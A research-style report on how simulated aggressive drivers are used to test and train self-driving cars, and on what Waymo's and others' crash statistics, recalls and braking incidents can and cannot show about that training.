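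Repeated trials also tend to resemble one another. Twenty drives past the same parked car, on the same street on the same afternoon, do not sample the variety of real obstacles, so the bound applies only to conditions like those in the trial. Converting a failure rate per encounter into a rate per kilometre requires knowing how often the event occurs in real traffic, which has to come from another source because a staged trial fixes that frequency. A car that fails in 5 per cent of dangerous cut-ins averages one failure every 20,000 kilometres if it meets one cut-in per 1,000 kilometres, but one every 200,000 kilometres if it meets one per 10,000.

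### Virtual drivers around a real car

Researchers at the University of Michigan addressed both problems by staging dangerous events often and then correcting the results for how rare those events are in real traffic. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) describes the work, which Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues published in *Nature*. A real automated car drives on a test track while a computer surrounds it with virtual traffic, a technique called augmented reality. If the car hits a virtual vehicle, the program records a crash, but nothing is damaged.

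The researchers trained the virtual drivers with dense reinforcement learning. Starting from data on real traffic, the method removes the stretches in which everyone behaves as expected and keeps the moments that demand action, such as when another driver runs a red light. A drive might contain 1,000 decisions by the surrounding drivers, of which only five could lead to a crash. Ordinary reinforcement learning would use all 1,000 to work out what caused the result, though most would add only noise. Dense reinforcement learning concentrates on the five, from which the virtual drivers learn which dangerous manoeuvres to make and when. Discarding the ordinary data does little harm here because the learner is an attacker, as in Liu and Feng's example.

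Crashes on the track are then far too common to give a realistic rate, so the program has to reweight them. The principle is the same as for planted cut-ins in training. Suppose that real drivers cut in dangerously in one encounter out of 10,000, and that the virtual drivers do it in one out of ten. In 1,000 encounters, there are 100 dangerous cut-ins, and the real car crashes in 20 of them. Each crash counts as

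0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001

of a crash, because cut-ins were 1,000 times as common as on the road. The estimated crash rate is 20 × 0.001 / 1,000, or one in 50,000 encounters. With cut-ins at their natural frequency, the car would need 50,000 encounters on average to produce a single crash. Michigan Engineering gives the saving in test miles as 99.99 per cent.

The method tests the automated car's policy without training it. Only the virtual drivers learn, so the 2023 track tests cannot show whether meeting dangerous drivers makes a policy more careful. Tsinghua University, where Feng now works, quotes him describing the work as "AI against AI", with one system used to validate another. Feng expects the same approach to speed up training too, and the team's later work on near misses moved in that direction.

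Trials that put a real car among virtual drivers come closest to bringing aggressive drivers into a physical test. They took place on an urban track at the University of Michigan's Mcity centre in Ann Arbor and a motorway track in nearby Ypsilanti. The virtual drivers make dangerous manoeuvres and the real car brakes and steers in response, so the test includes the car's real delays and tyres. It largely leaves out perception, because the car's cameras can't see virtual vehicles and the program has to insert them into the car's picture of its surroundings.

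The model of the virtual drivers is the only source of human behaviour in these trials, and the reweighting depends on that model being accurate. If the model assumes that drivers cut in dangerously in one encounter out of 10,000, but real drivers do so in one out of 1,000, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate. Mcity's simulations use traffic data from sensors at junctions in Ann Arbor and Detroit, but most of the drivers recorded are reacting to other human drivers, and people may behave differently around a driverless car.

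## The record of driverless cars on public roads

Robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, and they share the road with real drivers, whom a track test has to imitate. Waymo, an American operator owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to its published safety data. That is enough to measure crash rates with some confidence, but it is much harder to find out what produced those rates, because a robotaxi contains far more than a policy trained in a simulator.

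### What operators simulate

Waymo uses simulation for training and testing, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). The driving software trains in a closed-loop simulator, learning from rewards and penalties. In a second loop, a model called the Critic flags poor driving in recordings from the fleet. Waymo generates better alternatives, adds them to the training data and tests the revised software in the simulator before releasing it. The simulated scenes include potential collisions, bad weather and unusual behaviour by other road users. Waymo does not disclose how often such events occur in training, or how the reward weighs a crash against a delay.

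In February, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, a generative simulator that produces camera images and laser-scanner data. Examples include a car coming the wrong way, a reckless driver leaving the road, a broken-down truck blocking the street and a flooded cul-de-sac. Engineers can also replay a recorded drive with a different action, for instance to check whether the car could safely have driven "more confidently instead of yielding". Waymo presents these scenes as preparation for rare events and as a tougher safety benchmark. It does not specify which scenes it uses to train the driving policy and which it uses only for testing.

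Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go robotaxi service, presented a similar simulator called Apollo World on 3 November 2026. *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis* (Lucia, 2026) reports that Baidu uses it to test and validate the service, although the title mentions training. Liang Wang, chief architect of Baidu's driving group, calls it an "examiner". *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (Gasgoo, 2026) reports that the other cars and pedestrians in Apollo World react to the car under test, unlike those in replayed traffic. Baidu wants to reduce its road testing, which averages more than 700,000 kilometres for each new version of the driving model.

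Other developers put more emphasis on training. Xiaomi trained the policy in its small test fleet largely by self-play. *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (DoNews, 2026), a Chinese commentary on why world models struggle with roadworks, mentions a "reinforcement learning world model" from the supplier Momenta. None of these accounts gives the share of training made up of crashes or aggressive drivers.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

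Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same counties, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The comparison covers only surface streets. The human figures come from police reports, which Waymo adjusts upwards because an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported.

After adjustment for unreported crashes, Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and human drivers in 3.77, a reduction of 82 per cent. Without the adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 per cent. Waymo's cars were in three crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with 58 expected at the human rate, a reduction of 95 per cent. Because three is such a small count, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere between about 85 and 99 per cent.

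*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of this comparison, covers 56.7 million miles and divides the crashes into eleven types. Waymo's newer figures follow the same method. The table shows injury crashes over the 271.3 million miles and the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

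| Type of crash | Human drivers, expected | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Secondary, following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Secondary crashes are the most similar to the accident scenes in simulators. Waymo's cars had 59 per cent fewer secondary crashes with an injury, a smaller reduction than in most other categories. They had 19 secondary crashes in which an airbag went off, where 30 were expected, but the difference was not statistically significant. A driver has little control over a vehicle that another collision throws into its path, so one would expect a smaller reduction even from a very good policy. In the Tartu self-play experiments, too, a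 careful driver could do little about a reckless one.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study, reached a similar overall result with a different method. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American motor insurers, published it as a preprint in July. Teoh and colleagues read the crash reports that operators must file with the federal regulator and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 per million miles for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 0.32 times the human rate (95 per cent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40).

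The choice of benchmark matters a good deal in individual cities. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues puts it at 1.27. Waymo's figure gives more weight to dense districts and includes an allowance for unreported crashes, whereas the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area. Waymo's injury-crash rate is 90 per cent lower against its own benchmark. The IIHS study found a reduction of 76 per cent for injury crashes, but only 35 per cent for police-reportable crashes of all kinds.

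Injury figures also make robotaxis look slightly safer than they are, because the cars often drive empty. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. But airbags go off whether or not a Waymo car has passengers, and Waymo's data also show an 82 per cent reduction in crashes that set off an airbag.

No comparable rates exist for other American operators. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

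### Crashes begun by other drivers

Waymo's published comparison counts every crash, whoever caused it. Teoh and colleagues also judged who was responsible. They considered the Waymo car the main contributor in five of its 64 crashes and possibly so in another five. Other road users were mainly responsible for the remaining 54. These judgements rest on the operators' written accounts, which are often vague or partly blacked out.

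Rear-end crashes can be divided more objectively, by which vehicle hit the other. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars hit the car ahead twice, a rate 91 per cent below that of human drivers. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 13 times, a rate 40 per cent below the human one, although the confidence interval runs from 65 per cent lower to 3 per cent higher.

These figures don't show that Waymo's cars were hit more often than human drivers, as they should have been if they often braked in ways that surprised the drivers behind them. But the figures leave out light bumps that nobody would report to the police. Waymo's cars and the human drivers may also have been on different kinds of roads. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes.

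Rear-end crashes make up 48 per cent of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 17 per cent of those expected from human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crashes for driverless and human-driven cars, and explains that when the rate of one type of crash falls by more than the total rate, that type makes up a smaller share of crashes. Rear-end crashes have fallen by less than the total, so they make up a larger share. The larger share does not mean that people run into Waymo's cars unusually often.

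More recent crash reports show the same pattern. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment, reported between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, and in 24 more, someone ran into it from another direction. Two crashes involved no contact with the Waymo car, and responsibility for the other four was mixed or unclear.

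Liability insurance claims also help separate the two kinds of crash, because people file them against whoever they hold responsible. Waymo cites a study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which Waymo had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury than human drivers. Compared with drivers of recent car models, it had 86 and 90 per cent fewer.

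Waymo also rebuilt fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Only the second figure is relevant to other people's dangerous driving, but it comes from the company's simulator.

### Floods, closed lanes and school buses

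On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo reported the incident to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It recalled 3,791 vehicles. While engineers worked on a permanent remedy, the company used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when the cars could drive.

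Slowing down was wrong in this case, although it is a cautious response to an uncertain hazard. A measure of caution based on speed alone would have given the car a better score for slowing down.

A larger series of failures involved closed freeway lanes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April. On 18 May, seven more entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo said the software may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

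The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. In June, Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when the car might be in one. It also changed how it handles planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help.

The problem returned in the autumn, and in November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Two more recalls followed within days, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other manual traffic control (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488 and describes cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

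According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department's reasons included incidents in which three cars drove into construction zones near Burlingame. Another car tried to get past a highway patrol car that was deliberately holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault.

These failures involve cones, signs and hand gestures, which many object-level simulators leave out or represent crudely. A policy could encounter thousands of crashes and aggressive drivers in training and still not learn what a police officer's raised hand means.

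### Changes that make the cars more assertive

Features meant to keep Waymo's cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles caused some cars to set off too early after stopping for a school bus with flashing lights. The fault followed a software release dated 20 August 2025. The software moved the cars because it registered that they might be blocking the bus, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

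The features were not new, but the fault appeared because the August release also changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. It installed corrected software in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025.

A year later, NHTSA began to examine whether the correction had worked. Most of the reported incidents had occurred after 17 November, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. That count alone doesn't show that the correction failed, because it covers almost a year of driving by a growing fleet, whereas the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months. Comparing incidents per encounter with a stopped school bus before and after the correction would show whether it worked.

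The August release was not a deliberate attempt to make the cars less cautious around children. Waymo does, however, use simulated replays of yielding to study whether its cars give way more than they need to. It has not published how often those replays lead to software changes, or whether its cars wait less or accept shorter gaps in traffic from one release to the next.

### Hard braking and cars that block the road

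Too much caution can also cause crashes. Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, recalled nearly 1,200 vehicles because they could brake hard unnecessarily, and DoNews reports that some cases led to collisions and injuries. In the IIHS data, Cruise had seven rear-end crashes, which made up 17 per cent of its police-reportable driverless crashes, compared with 30 per cent of Waymo's. This lower share does not contradict the recall, because Cruise did not publish the mileage needed to calculate how often its rear-end crashes happened.

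Hard braking has also hurt people inside the cars. The news site TechCrunch obtained workplace-injury records that listed at least 24 injuries to test drivers at Waymo and Zoox in 2024 and 2025, as Richman (2026) reports in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*. Zoox drivers told TechCrunch that their cars were still braking too hard in July 2026, sometimes for objects that were not there. Transdev, the contractor that employs Waymo's test drivers, reported 11 of the 2025 injuries, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*.

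Some of this braking may have been the right decision, as when a Waymo car braked hard for children in its path and its test driver missed 175 days of work. Another Waymo test driver, in Phoenix, missed more than 150 days after a braking event that nobody explained. The published accounts do not give the miles driven or the share of braking events with no real hazard, so they cannot show whether robotaxis brake hard more often than people do.

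A stationary car can be dangerous too. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane just beyond an entrance ramp. More than two minutes later, an SUV trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell onto the road below. Understanding AI concludes that most of Waymo's possible mistakes in the 78 crashes were stopping in a bad place or staying there too long. In April 2026, Baidu's robotaxis shut down across Wuhan, China, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

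There is less evidence about robotaxis at accident scenes. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, lists disruption to emergency services and traffic in San Francisco and Dallas. It gives no rate and does not separate crash scenes from other emergencies. Researchers count blocked episodes in simulation, but the operators' published safety data contain no equivalent figure, and crash reports may not include a car that gets stuck behind a wreck.

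### Why fleet results cannot be traced to training

If a Waymo car meets a burning vehicle and turns round, people outside the company cannot tell from the manoeuvre what caused it. The learned policy may have produced the turn after training on similar scenes. But Waymo's software also includes a vision-language model that can recommend another route in this situation, and a separate validation layer that checks every path before the car follows it. A remote worker may also have given advice, or an updated map may have marked the street as closed.

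The human crash rate used for comparison includes drivers who are drunk, tired, speeding or looking at a phone. A hand-written program that kept to the speed limit and monitored the road constantly might avoid many of the same crashes. Waymo's low crash rate is therefore good evidence about the safety of its whole service, but it doesn't show how much simulated crashes contributed.

Failures are just as hard to trace to simulated training. In February, Waymo published a simulation of a flooded residential cul-de-sac, and in April one of its cars drove into a real flood on a faster road. This does not show that the simulated training failed, because the settings differed and Waymo has not disclosed whether its policy trained on floods at all. The car had also detected the water, so the fault may have been in how the software compared the risk of crossing it with the risk of stopping.

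Waymo's crash statistics also combine all its software releases. As the company explains, dividing the miles into smaller groups would make the results less precise, but combining the releases hides any change in the crash rate that followed a new way of training. Even crash rates for each release would be hard to interpret, because a release usually changes several things at once, as the release that caused the school-bus fault did.

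### A comparison that could isolate the effect

An operator could answer the question by training two versions of its software from the same starting point. One would train with simulated crashes and aggressive drivers, and the other would get the same amount of training in ordinary traffic. Both would use the same reward, network, maps, sensors, validation layer and rules for remote help. Each version would have to pass the normal safety tests before carrying passengers, and the operator would then assign the two versions at random to cars in the same cities on the same days.

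Comparing two versions of the driving software by their crashes alone would be slow. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, detecting a 20 per cent reduction with 80 per cent probability, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, would take about 530 million miles with each version. Waymo's whole fleet covered roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, a trial using the whole fleet would last about five years. Detecting a halving of the crash rate would take about 70 million miles with each version, or about eight months.

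Measuring more frequent events would give results sooner. If a car braked hard once every 1,000 miles, a 20 per cent difference would show up after about 350,000 miles with each version, which the fleet covers in less than two days. The operator could also record short times-to-collision, following gaps, waiting times at obstructions, requests for remote help and the number of cars rescued. It would have to publish these alongside the crashes, separated by who began them.

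Training a third version with several times as many simulated crashes would show whether adding more crashes only makes the car slower beyond some point.
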